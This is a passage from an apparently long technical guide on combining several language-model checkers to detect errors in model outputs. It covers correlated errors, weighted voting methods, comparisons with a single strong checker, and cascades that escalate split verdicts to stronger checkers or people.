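Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a task where errors have a size and can cancel out. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 estimation questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random variation around it.

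Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, because averaging removes only the random variation, which was typically less than a tenth of the total variance. If the answers had been centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Different models also tended to err in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

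Three rounds of debate among the models reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the average error on each question almost unchanged. Checkers should therefore give their verdicts separately, because agreement reached after they have read one another's answers is much weaker evidence that the verdict is correct.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

A checker that solves the problem itself can catch the generator's mistake even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two wrong answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers match, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among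 the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

On the HELM figures, when the generator and checker both get a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so comparing their answers would miss those errors. Some of this agreement is probably due to test writers including wrong options meant to be tempting. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for developer and, where they knew it, architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their similarity score.

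Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

### What pairwise correlation can't reveal

If a panel flags an output whenever any checker does, the errors that matter are those that every checker misses. You can't work out how many there are from pairwise correlations. Here are two invented panels of three checkers, each tested on 100 wrong outputs:

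| Number of wrong outputs | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers miss | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly two miss | 36 | 0 |
| Exactly one misses | 18 | 54 |
| None misses | 46 | 34 |

In both panels, each checker misses 30 outputs and each pair jointly misses 12. Every pairwise correlation is 0.14, and both panels have 2.33 effective votes. If one flag is enough to catch an output, panel A misses none and panel B misses 12. If a majority must flag it, panel A misses 36 and panel B still misses 12. Which panel is better therefore depends on the voting rule and can't be determined from effective votes.

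Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the problem in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many small open models. On 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17 (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the overlap between every pair predicted 2.3%, or about eight problems. A simpler version that used only the average correlation predicted 2.1%.

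Seventeen is a small count, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The errors were made in answering questions, not in judging someone else's answers, so the result applies most directly to checkers that solve the problem themselves.

Chen also found that the all-wrong rate depends on the form of the answer. When the models had to write their own answers to the graduate-level GPQA questions instead of choosing an option, all of them failed on the same 12.7%. With four options and 67 models, at least one model will often pick the right answer by luck. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same weakness, because a single checker that flags almost everything makes a panel's all-miss rate very low.

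### Close votes and confident mistakes

A split vote is a warning, but a panel can still make most of its mistakes when the vote isn't split. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven mostly inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge 3,241 short programs. A full set of tests determined which programs were correct.

| Vote | Programs | Wrong majority verdicts | Error rate |
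|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 525 | 199 | 38% |
| 5 to 2 or wider | 2,716 | 370 | 14% |
| All | 3,241 | 569 | 18% |

The error rate was almost three times as high on the closest votes. But 65% of the wrong verdicts had a margin of at least three votes, so reviewing only the 4–3 splits would miss them.

Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running 20% of the tests. This can change the majority verdict only when the vote is 4 to 3. On those programs, replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy by 11.2 points, although the number of effective votes hardly changed. That number is an average over all the programs, so it can barely change even when accuracy rises a lot on a small group of them.

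Running code provides different evidence from reading it, but the errors still overlapped. The partial tests were right on 87.6% of all the programs and 81.7% of those with close votes. When Shu simulated test results with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors, the gain on close votes was larger than with the real tests, at 14.6 points. The real tests had the advantage of never rejecting a correct program, because they were a subset of the tests that defined correctness.

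### Checking in a different way

The most encouraging evidence comes from changing how the checkers work rather than which models they use. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each of which must be explicitly justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges then decide whether each justification supports everything that changed in that step, so an unstated assumption should show up as an unsupported change.

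Saldivar and Slivinski compared Theoria with two judges that scored whole answers, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, on 185 expert questions. Each method accepted 105 answers. Theoria and Opus each accepted eight wrong answers, but only two of these were the same. They conclude that the methods fail on largely different problems.

Methods that each miss few errors will have few misses in common, so the overlap should be compared with what we would expect if their misses were independent. The generator had given 30 wrong answers. If Theoria and Opus each missed eight of them independently, they would both miss about two on average (8 × 8 / 30).

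| Pair | Wrong answers each accepted | Both accepted | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria and Opus | 8 and 8 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Theoria and Codex | 8 and 7 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Opus and Codex | 8 and 7 | 4 | 1.9 |

Theoria and Opus look independent here, with much less overlap than in Kohli's panel. But Theoria overlapped with Codex just as much as Opus did, so the step-by-step format had no consistent advantage. The counts are also tiny. Two independent methods that missed eight and seven of the 30 would share at least four misses about 6% of the time.

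In a second experiment, GPT-5.5 judged 95 proofs, each with one planted error, in both formats. Checking step by step caught 90 errors, and judging the whole proof caught 79. The difference was largest for hidden assumptions, where step-by-step checking caught 29 of 32 and whole-proof judging caught 20. Whole-proof judging caught only one of the five errors that step-by-step checking missed. Both formats missed the other four, compared with an expected 0.8 if their misses were independent. On these planted errors, step-by-step checking was better, and adding whole-proof judging to it would have helped very little.

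### Voting rules that allow for shared errors

A weighted vote that assumes the checkers are independent counts shared evidence more than once. In the nested pair at the start of this section, a flag from both checkers multiplies the odds of an error by 10 (0.50 / 0.05), the same as a flag from the conservative checker alone. The independence weights multiply the odds by another 2 for the aggressive checker's flag. They also double-count when neither checker flags, which makes the output look safer than it is.

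With two checkers and enough labelled outputs, you can avoid this by counting the wrong and correct outputs in each of the four verdict patterns. Six checkers have 64 patterns, and many of them will contain too few outputs to count. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, deal with this by modelling only individual verdicts and pairs. Let *x_j* be 1 if checker *j* flags an output and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the odds that the output is wrong is then

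*b* + Σ *a_j* *x_j* + Σ *c_jk* *x_j* *x_k*,

where the last sum covers every pair of checkers. A negative *c_jk* reduces the weight of a double flag from two checkers that tend to raise false alarms together. If two checkers are linked equally strongly on wrong and correct outputs, their pair term disappears, and the link affects only the other weights. The method estimates all these numbers from unlabelled verdicts, using the same alternating procedure as Dawid and Skene's method.

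Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 68% |

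These large gains are over other voting rules, not over the best single judge. The method also needs a lot of data. With six judges, it has to estimate 43 numbers, and these results used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

The fitted rule can also give strange results. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, judges vote almost as a bloc on one kind of item, and the bloc is sometimes wrong. The best rule in that case depends on how strongly the judges agree, regardless of which way they vote. For a panel of checkers, this could mean flagging an output because nearly every checker passed it. It would be unwise to trust such a rule without testing it on labelled outputs.

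*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect both an answer's true quality and hidden influences, such as a shared liking for long answers. The method separates links between particular judges from influences that affect many judges at once. It then treats the strongest shared influence as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that influence.

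The CARE paper tests its method on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. The largest improvement it highlights is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote. On the same dataset, a plain average of the scores also did much better than the majority vote, and CARE's error was only about 9% lower than the average's. CARE has two versions, and the better one varied by dataset, so you need labels to know which to use. On SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while a plain average scored 63.4%.

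CARE's main assumption fails when a shared bias affects the judges' scores more than quality does. The tendency to flag recent papers in HALLMARK could be such a bias. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which influence reflects quality.

Kohli is more pessimistic about complex voting methods. Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Weights based on the judges' correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not test the model with pair terms, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. Better voting can correct for double-counted evidence, but if every checker passes a wrong output, it can't distinguish that output from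 the correct ones they all pass.

### Running the test on your own panel

The test can reuse the labelled outputs and verdicts that you collected to measure each checker's error profile. Among the wrong outputs, you count how many each checker misses and how many each pair misses together. Here is an invented result for 200 wrong outputs, where checker A misses 100, B misses 40 and C misses 20:

| Checkers | Both or all miss | Expected if independent | Largest possible overlap |
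|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27 | 20 | 40 |
| A and C | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| B and C | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 2 | 20 |

The expected number of shared misses for a pair is the product of their individual miss counts divided by 200. To see whether chance could explain the excess, you can shuffle one checker's verdicts among the wrong outputs a few thousand times and count how often the overlap is at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling only within groups of similar outputs, as Kohli did, shows how much of the overlap comes from some groups being harder. If most of it does, replacing one checker with another of similar ability may not help much, and the panel may need a stronger checker or better evidence, such as a source text or a test that runs the code.

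The same counts on correct outputs show whether the checkers raise false alarms together. That overlap matters most if you plan to act only when several checkers flag an output.

When labels are scarce, a method from Gorbett and colleagues can find some of the errors that two checkers share. You give both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate prompts. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, even if you don't know which claim is true. The count is a minimum because the method misses cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those answers are consistent. In the tests that corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text verdicts, depending on the dataset.

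An output that is labeled incorrect but passes every checker is worth having a person review, because the label may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Once the labels are settled, the next step is to calculate a confidence interval for the all-miss rate. In the invented panel, all three checkers miss 6 of 200 wrong outputs, or 3%, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 6.4%. The 1% rate expected if the checkers made mistakes independently falls just below this interval. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 10,000 contains 1,000 errors, and the interval implies that all three checkers would miss between 11 and 64 of them.

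## Comparing the panel with a single strong checker

You can't tell whether a panel was worth building just from how many errors it misses. Spending the same money on one stronger checker, or on asking your best cheap checker several times, might have caught more.

### A fair comparison

To find out, have each option judge the same labelled outputs, at the same false-alarm rate and for the same total cost. If you leave out the false-alarm rate, a panel can seem to win only because it flags more. Suppose a strong checker catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs. Three cheap checkers each catch 45% and flag 11%, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough, the panel catches 1 − 0.55³, or 83%, of the errors. That looks better than the strong checker until you count the false alarms. On 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the numbers are:

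| | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strong checker | 80 | 90 |
| Panel, one flag is enough | 83 | 266 |
| Strong checker plus random flags | 84 | 266 |
| Panel with fewer flags | 53 | 90 |

The third row keeps the strong checker's flags and adds a random 22% of the outputs it passed. Although the added flags are random, the strong checker now catches more errors than the panel. Lowering its threshold would do better still. In the last row, the panel flags an output when at least two members do, plus a random quarter of the outputs that exactly one member flagged. The panel then flags as few correct outputs as the strong checker does, but catches only 53 errors.

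The cost should cover everything the checkers read and write, including any hidden reasoning you pay for. At the prices in Shen and colleagues' tests, one medium-effort Opus review costs as much as about twelve high-effort Haiku reviews. If the price difference is smaller, the panel has to be smaller to cost the same as the single review.

The comparison needs two baselines besides the strong checker. The first is the panel's best single member, chosen on outputs not used in the comparison, because the member that scores best on any one set was probably also lucky on it. The second is that same member, run as many times as the panel makes calls and given its own voting threshold. This extends the repeat run used earlier to test a second checker.

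Small differences take a lot of labelled outputs to detect. If two options judge the same *n* outputs, and exactly one of them is right on a share *c*, the smallest difference you can expect to detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √(*c* / *n*).

With 200 wrong outputs and *c* at 15%, the smallest gap in detection rate you could identify is nearly 8 percentage points. To identify a gap of 3 points, you would need about 1,300 wrong outputs.

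### Varied checks or the same check repeated

Naik and colleagues included most of these baselines when they tested checkers on mathematical proofs. The checkers were two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and four smaller open models (two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3.5). Language models had written the proofs, which were for olympiad-level problems, and human experts had graded them. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini at low effort. Nearly all of the gap came from missed errors. The small models' miss rate on faulty proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

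When the small models missed an error, they often repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing step themselves. To see whether better prompts could prevent this, Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B on 140 faulty proofs. One of the resulting prompts uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by having it repair each proof and reject any that need concrete changes.

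With 12 such prompts, at least one located the error in 137 of the 140 proofs, while the strictest prompt alone located only 108. This shows that the model can recognise most of the errors, but it isn't a usable detection rate, because the search had tuned the prompts on those same proofs and because single prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs in a larger test. A panel that rejected a proof whenever any prompt flagged it would reject at least that many. With another model, Qwen3.5-35B, the prompts found only 90 of the 140 errors.

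A second search therefore looked for a set of prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting checker calls one model 12 times, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as checking that each theorem's conditions hold. It flags a proof if at least five calls reject it. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% with its best ordinary prompt to 85.2%, above that of both frontier models.

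Part of this gain could come from flagging errors more readily, since the small models had been missing too many. But repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than using varied prompts, even when Naik and colleagues chose the best voting threshold for the repeated prompt. One long prompt with all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Running separate, varied checks therefore seems to help, at least on proofs.

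The comparison with frontier models is less clear. On the largest dataset, the 12 calls to GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of faulty proofs and flagged 14% of correct ones. Gemini at low effort missed the same share of faulty proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort missed only 5%. But GPT-5.2 also raised more false alarms, and the study doesn't compare it with the 12 calls at the same false-alarm rate. The study also doesn't compare the price of 12 small calls with that of one frontier call. A single high-effort call to GPT-OSS-120B may be a simpler option, because the 12 calls at normal effort did not beat it on balanced accuracy on a 400-proof subset.

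In an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) varied both the prompts and the models. They built 20 checkers from two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They asked each checker to examine a different aspect of an answer (such as its logic or facts) in a different way (such as step by step or by looking for edge cases). For each kind of question, they used validation data to choose the most useful checkers. A generator then wrote 16 answers to each question, and the system picked the one that the most checkers approved.

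They compared each of these mixed panels with its best checker, asked the same number of times. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the selected answer was right.

| Generator | MMLU-Pro, mixed panel | MMLU-Pro, best checker repeated | GPQA, mixed panel | GPQA, best checker repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7 | 66.3 | 42 | 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3 | 71.0 | 49 | 55 |
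| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 64.7 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.0 | 59 | 58 |

The mixed panel won seven of the eight comparisons. Including its one loss, it scored an average of about 1.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 1.5 points higher on GPQA. The comparisons used 300 MMLU-Pro questions and 100 GPQA questions, so the smallest difference in the table is a single question. The direction is encouraging, but a gain this small is a weak reason to maintain a mixed panel.

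Fact-checking gives a less favourable result. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave every system the same prepared evidence for each of 300 claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. One system, called the Tribunal, divides the work into roles. Two roles propose quotations that bear on the claim, a program checks that the quotations appear in the evidence, and an auditor decides what each one shows without knowing what the proposer said it showed. The program then works out a verdict or abstains. A combined system uses the Tribunal's verdict when there is one and a single judge's verdict otherwise.

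| System | Correct verdicts of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| The same judge, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| The same judge, combined with the Tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Gemma 4 31B as judge | 157 | 3,909 | 59 |

This version of the Tribunal used the same 9-billion-parameter model in every role. It scored three points higher than a single judge, but so did a vote across five runs of that judge with the evidence in a different order each time. Without the repeated runs for comparison, the gain would have seemed to come from the roles. The gain from voting is also uncertain. The vote was right on 17 claims that the single judge got wrong, and wrong on 7 that the judge got right. If the two were equally accurate,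 a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time.

The proof prompts target different kinds of faults, whereas the Tribunal's roles all depend on how one auditor interprets the quotations. Pavlíček and colleagues found that changing the model that proposed quotations changed whether the Tribunal was correct on only 8% to 10% of claims, while changing the auditor's size did so on about twice as many. A second check that always ends with the same auditor adds less variety than its number of calls suggests.

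### Weak members and how to weight them

One good checker can be better than a panel that contains it. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs, and you add two weak checkers that each catch 60% and flag 40%. Even if all three err independently, a majority vote catches only 79% of errors and flags 21% of correct outputs.

The logarithmic weights described earlier prevent this damage by giving the good checker a weight of 2.2 and each weak one 0.4. But the panel then does exactly as well as its best member, because six weak checkers would have to agree to overturn the good one's verdict, so the extra calls are wasted. A panel of weak members therefore needs to be large and well weighted, with its members' errors close to independent.

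Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built such a panel, called Weaver. It uses 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are ordinary language models acting as judges, and others are reward models, which developers train to score answers by how much people would like them. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers and Weaver picks one as follows:

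1. It rescales each checker's scores to run from 0 to 1, because different models use different scales.
2. It turns each score into a yes or a no, using a threshold based on a few labelled questions.
3. It drops checkers that give nearly always the same verdict. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, for example, it drops any checker that approves fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them.
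4. It estimates the remaining checkers' error rates from how often each pair agrees.
5. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the verdicts on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct, then picks the most probable one.

The fourth step works because, if two checkers err independently, the share of answers that both flag is

*b* *d*₁ *d*₂ + (1 − *b*) *f*₁ *f*₂,

and the share that the first one flags is *b* *d*₁ + (1 − *b*) *f*₁. Weaver gets the base rate *b* from the labelled questions and searches for the detection and false-alarm rates that best fit these equations for all the checkers at once. (Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate *b* as well.)

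With three checkers, you can do the calculation by hand. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, and the covariance of the flags is 0.09 for A and B, 0.06 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C. As before, each covariance is *b*(1 − *b*), here 0.25, times the two checkers' gaps between detection rate and false-alarm rate. The square of A's gap is therefore (0.09 × 0.06) / (0.25 × 0.06) = 0.36, so A's gap is 60 points. If A flags 45% of all answers, it must catch 75% of the wrong ones and flag 15% of the correct ones. As with Dawid and Skene's method, reversing the sign of every gap would fit the data equally well, so Weaver assumes that most checkers do better than chance.

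Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU's college-level questions and MMLU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy over the four.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote among 100 answers, no checkers | 72.2% |
| Top reward model on a public leaderboard | 72.7% |
| Plain average of the top ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 71.6% |
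| Weaver | 87.7% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, first answer | 86.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

As in the three-checker example, the plain average of ten reward models did worse than the one ranked highest on a public leaderboard. Weaver did far better than either. But a public leaderboard is a poor way to find the best checker for a particular task. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ranked the checkers by accuracy on the task itself and added them one at a time, the panel improved on the best checker by up to 8.5%. That is a fairer estimate of what the other checkers contributed than the 15-point gap in the table.

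The table also doesn't show that Weaver beats a strong checker, because the o3-mini figure comes from a model answering the questions itself. No frontier model judged Llama's 100 answers. The two methods also use very different amounts of compute. Before dropping any checkers, Weaver needs 3,300 scores per question, compared with one answer from o3-mini.

Weaver needs only a few labels to improve its accuracy substantially. With no labels and a fixed threshold of 0.5, its average accuracy was 79.0%. Adjusting the threshold with labels for 1% of the questions, usually 5 to 10 questions, raised accuracy to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. More labels made no further difference. In a separate test, dropping the checkers with extreme approval rates raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

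Learning the weights directly doesn't work with very few labels. Learned weights beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points when every answer was labelled, but their accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when only 1% of the data had labels.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a similar problem. They trained models to judge whether a geometry solution has the right final answer, then trained another model to combine nine sets of these judgements. The combination picked the right answer on 52.3% of problems, compared with 59.3% for the best single checker. They attribute this to weak checkers diluting the best one's signal and to too little data for training the combining model. The scores seem to come from 81 problems, so the difference is only about six problems, but the extra checkers brought no visible benefit.

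A simpler combination of three versions of one checker, trained from different random starting points, beat the best single checker by 1.23 percentage points. In another test, similar combinations beat the average of their members by 1.15 to 2.58 points. The best member is harder to beat than the average, so some of those gains might disappear in a comparison with it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the harder baseline, the most accurate single judge, and also found small gains. Taking a middle score from four judges improved on the best of them by at most 1.0 to 2.3 points, depending on the test condition. Kohli's nine-judge panel gained even less.

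Weaver's advantage may partly come from having more varied checkers, whose scores had an average correlation of only about 0.03. Checkers that all judged correctness well would agree much more often, so the low correlation suggests a large pool of weak, varied signals, which is where careful weighting helps most. A panel of three or four popular models is unlikely to have the same properties.

If running 33 checkers takes too much computation, a single small model can be trained to reproduce their combined judgement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to read a question and an answer together and predict Weaver's probability that the answer is correct. On GPQA, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that it uses 99.97% less computation, but the totals they give for 100 answers (35.35 exaFLOPs for the panel and 1.01 for the small model) work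 out to a reduction of about 97%.

The small model was trained on 80% of the questions in the dataset and tested on the other 20%, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a different task. But for someone who checks the same kind of output every day, training a small model this way may be the best use of a large panel. You run the panel once to produce training data, and afterwards pay for only one very small checker.

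### When the larger model is the worse checker

A larger model can be a weaker checker than a smaller one. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-27B got 30 fewer verdicts right than the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. It was more accurate when it reached a decision (81% against 75%), but it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model.

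One claim said that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The larger one did not, because nothing in the evidence linked those names to the event. Its decision is defensible because the prompt asks for evidence of the whole claim.

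If you used these models as checkers and let through only claims they labeled supported, the 27B model would wrongly flag 61 of the 105 supported claims, and the 9B model would wrongly flag 33. Because the larger model flags claims more readily, a fair comparison would require setting both to the same false-alarm rate. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt with the smaller model, turned off reasoning, and used compressed versions of all the models. Their result is a good reason to test a larger checker before paying for it, but it doesn't show that small checkers are generally better.

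A badly adjusted checker also makes a panel look good. Combining the 27B judge with a Tribunal that used the 9B model as auditor raised the judge's score by ten points, the largest such gain in the study. The combination reached 186 correct verdicts, the same number as the 9B judge alone, which took 46 seconds per claim.

That combination may have worked because one model often declined to decide and the other decided readily. Using models from different families did not guarantee different errors. The overlap in errors was 0.78 between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, which both often declined to decide, but only 0.52 between the two Qwen models. Both figures are corrected for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity score.

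In geometry, a larger checker outperformed a smaller trained one only after it was trained too. Yue and Qu's trained 7-billion-parameter checker led to the right answer on 53.4% of 184 hard problems, compared with 47.3% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on the same data raised its result to 57.6%. Size can also matter more than how calls are organised when a model has to rely on its own knowledge. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a multiple-choice experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, in which none of the ways they organised calls to an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single call to the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

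### Picking the best answer or judging one

Cheap panels gain the most when they pick one answer out of many, which is easier than deciding whether to flag a single output. Suppose a checker scores a correct answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6 on one question, then 0.5 and 0.2 on another. It picks the correct answer both times, but no fixed threshold separates correct answers from wrong ones, because the wrong answer to the first question scores higher than the correct answer to the second. Scoring every answer to a question too high or too low doesn't affect which one the checker picks, but it causes misses and false alarms when the checker judges a single output.

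When there are many candidate answers, you can also take a majority vote without any checkers. For GPT-4o, the strongest generator that Lifshitz and colleagues tested, a majority vote among its 16 answers did at least as well as their panel on all four tests. On competition mathematics, a single reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 80.7%, compared with 77.3% for the vote and 76.3% for the panel.

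The result also depends on how often the generator reaches the right answer. In Yue and Qu's main test, a vote weighted by the checker's scores picked the right answer on 76% of problems where at least three of the 16 attempts had reached it, and on 5% of problems where only one had.

Finally, a solution can reach the right answer without sound reasoning. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 review 195 geometry solutions that ended in the right number, and it rated the reasoning as supported in only 12. It may have been too strict in some cases because the text left out details of the diagrams. If you care only about the final number, flagging the other 183 would produce 183 false alarms, but if you need a valid derivation, most of those flags may be correct.

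The studies of proofs and fact-checking are therefore a better guide to flagging single outputs than Weaver's 87.7%. Weaver produces a probability for each answer, so you could flag any answer below a chosen value. You would still have to measure how many errors that catches and compare the result with how many a strong checker catches at the same false-alarm rate.

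## Sending unsettled cases to a stronger checker or a person

The simplest way to act on the verdicts of several cheap checkers is to release an output when they all pass it, reject it when they all flag it, and send it to a stronger checker or a person when they disagree. A system that tries cheap models before expensive ones is called a cascade. It saves money only if the cheap checkers agree often enough, and their shared verdicts must usually be right for it to be safe.

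### What escalation costs

This example uses the earlier conservative checker (50% detection, 5% false alarms) and aggressive checker (90% detection, 45% false alarms). It assumes that their mistakes are independent and that 10% of outputs are wrong. It also assumes that each cheap check costs 1 unit and that a check by a strong checker, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, costs 10.

Out of 1,000 outputs, the cheap pair releases 475, including 5 wrong ones, and rejects 65, including 20 correct ones. The two checkers disagree on the other 460, of which 50 are wrong. The strong checker flags 45 of the wrong ones and about 20 of the 410 correct ones. Overall, the pipeline flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and 41 of the 900 correct ones. The cheap checks cost 2 units per output and the escalations add an average of 4.6, for a total of 6.6.

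| Pipeline | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share escalated | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong checker on everything | 90% | 5% | – | 10 |
| Escalate splits, independent mistakes | 90% | 4.5% | 46% | 6.6 |
| Escalate splits, fully nested mistakes | 86% | 7% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Escalate everything that either checker flags | 85.5% | 2.4% | 52% | 7.2 |
| Aggressive checker only, escalate its flags | 81% | 2.3% | 50% | 6.0 |

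The saving disappears if each cheap check costs about 2.7 units, because two of them plus the escalations then cost 10.

In the third row, the aggressive checker flags everything the conservative one flags, so the two disagree less often and fewer cases are escalated. The pipeline gets cheaper but its results get worse, so a low escalation rate is not by itself a good sign.

The last two rows, which assume independent mistakes, show what the automatic rejections and the conservative checker contribute. Half of the false alarms in the second row come from outputs that the cheap pair rejected automatically. Escalating those outputs as well halves the false-alarm rate but lowers detection, because the strong checker passes some errors that both cheap checkers had caught. Dropping the conservative checker saves 0.6 units and lowers detection by 9 points.

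All these figures assume that the strong checker makes its mistakes independently of the cheap ones, but outputs that split a panel may be harder than average. If the strong checker caught only 70% of the escalated errors, detection in the second row would fall to 80%.

### Cascades that escalate on disagreement

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, give a general formula for the cost. Let *k* be the number of cheap models, *γ* the cost of one of them as a share of the large model's cost, and *e* the share of cases escalated. If the cheap models run one after another, the cascade's cost as a share of the large model's is

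*kγ* + *e*.

For the worked pair, this is 0.2 + 0.46, or 0.66. In the worst case, every case goes to the large model and each cheap model costs as much as the large one, so the cascade costs *k* + 1 times as much as the large model alone.

An escalation rule is called safe if the cheap models settle at most a small share *ε* of all cases wrongly. The cascade's error rate can then exceed the large model's by at most *ε*. This holds however much the models' mistakes overlap, and you can estimate *ε* by labelling a sample of settled cases. The pair in the worked example settles 2.5% of outputs wrongly if its mistakes are independent and 5.5% if they are nested. For checking, though, one overall limit is too loose. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, an *ε* of 1% would let the panel release half of all errors.

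In the tests with commercial services, three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters answered first, at $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens. If they disagreed, three larger models answered, and if those also disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B answered at $5.00. Across all the image and language tests, the cheaper tiers settled 52% to 93% of cases, and accuracy usually matched or beat that of the best single model. The reported prices were 2 to 25 times lower than those of other cascades, but this does not show the savings over sending everything to the strongest model. On rented hardware, the cascade cost 10% to 30% less than the best single model on language tasks.

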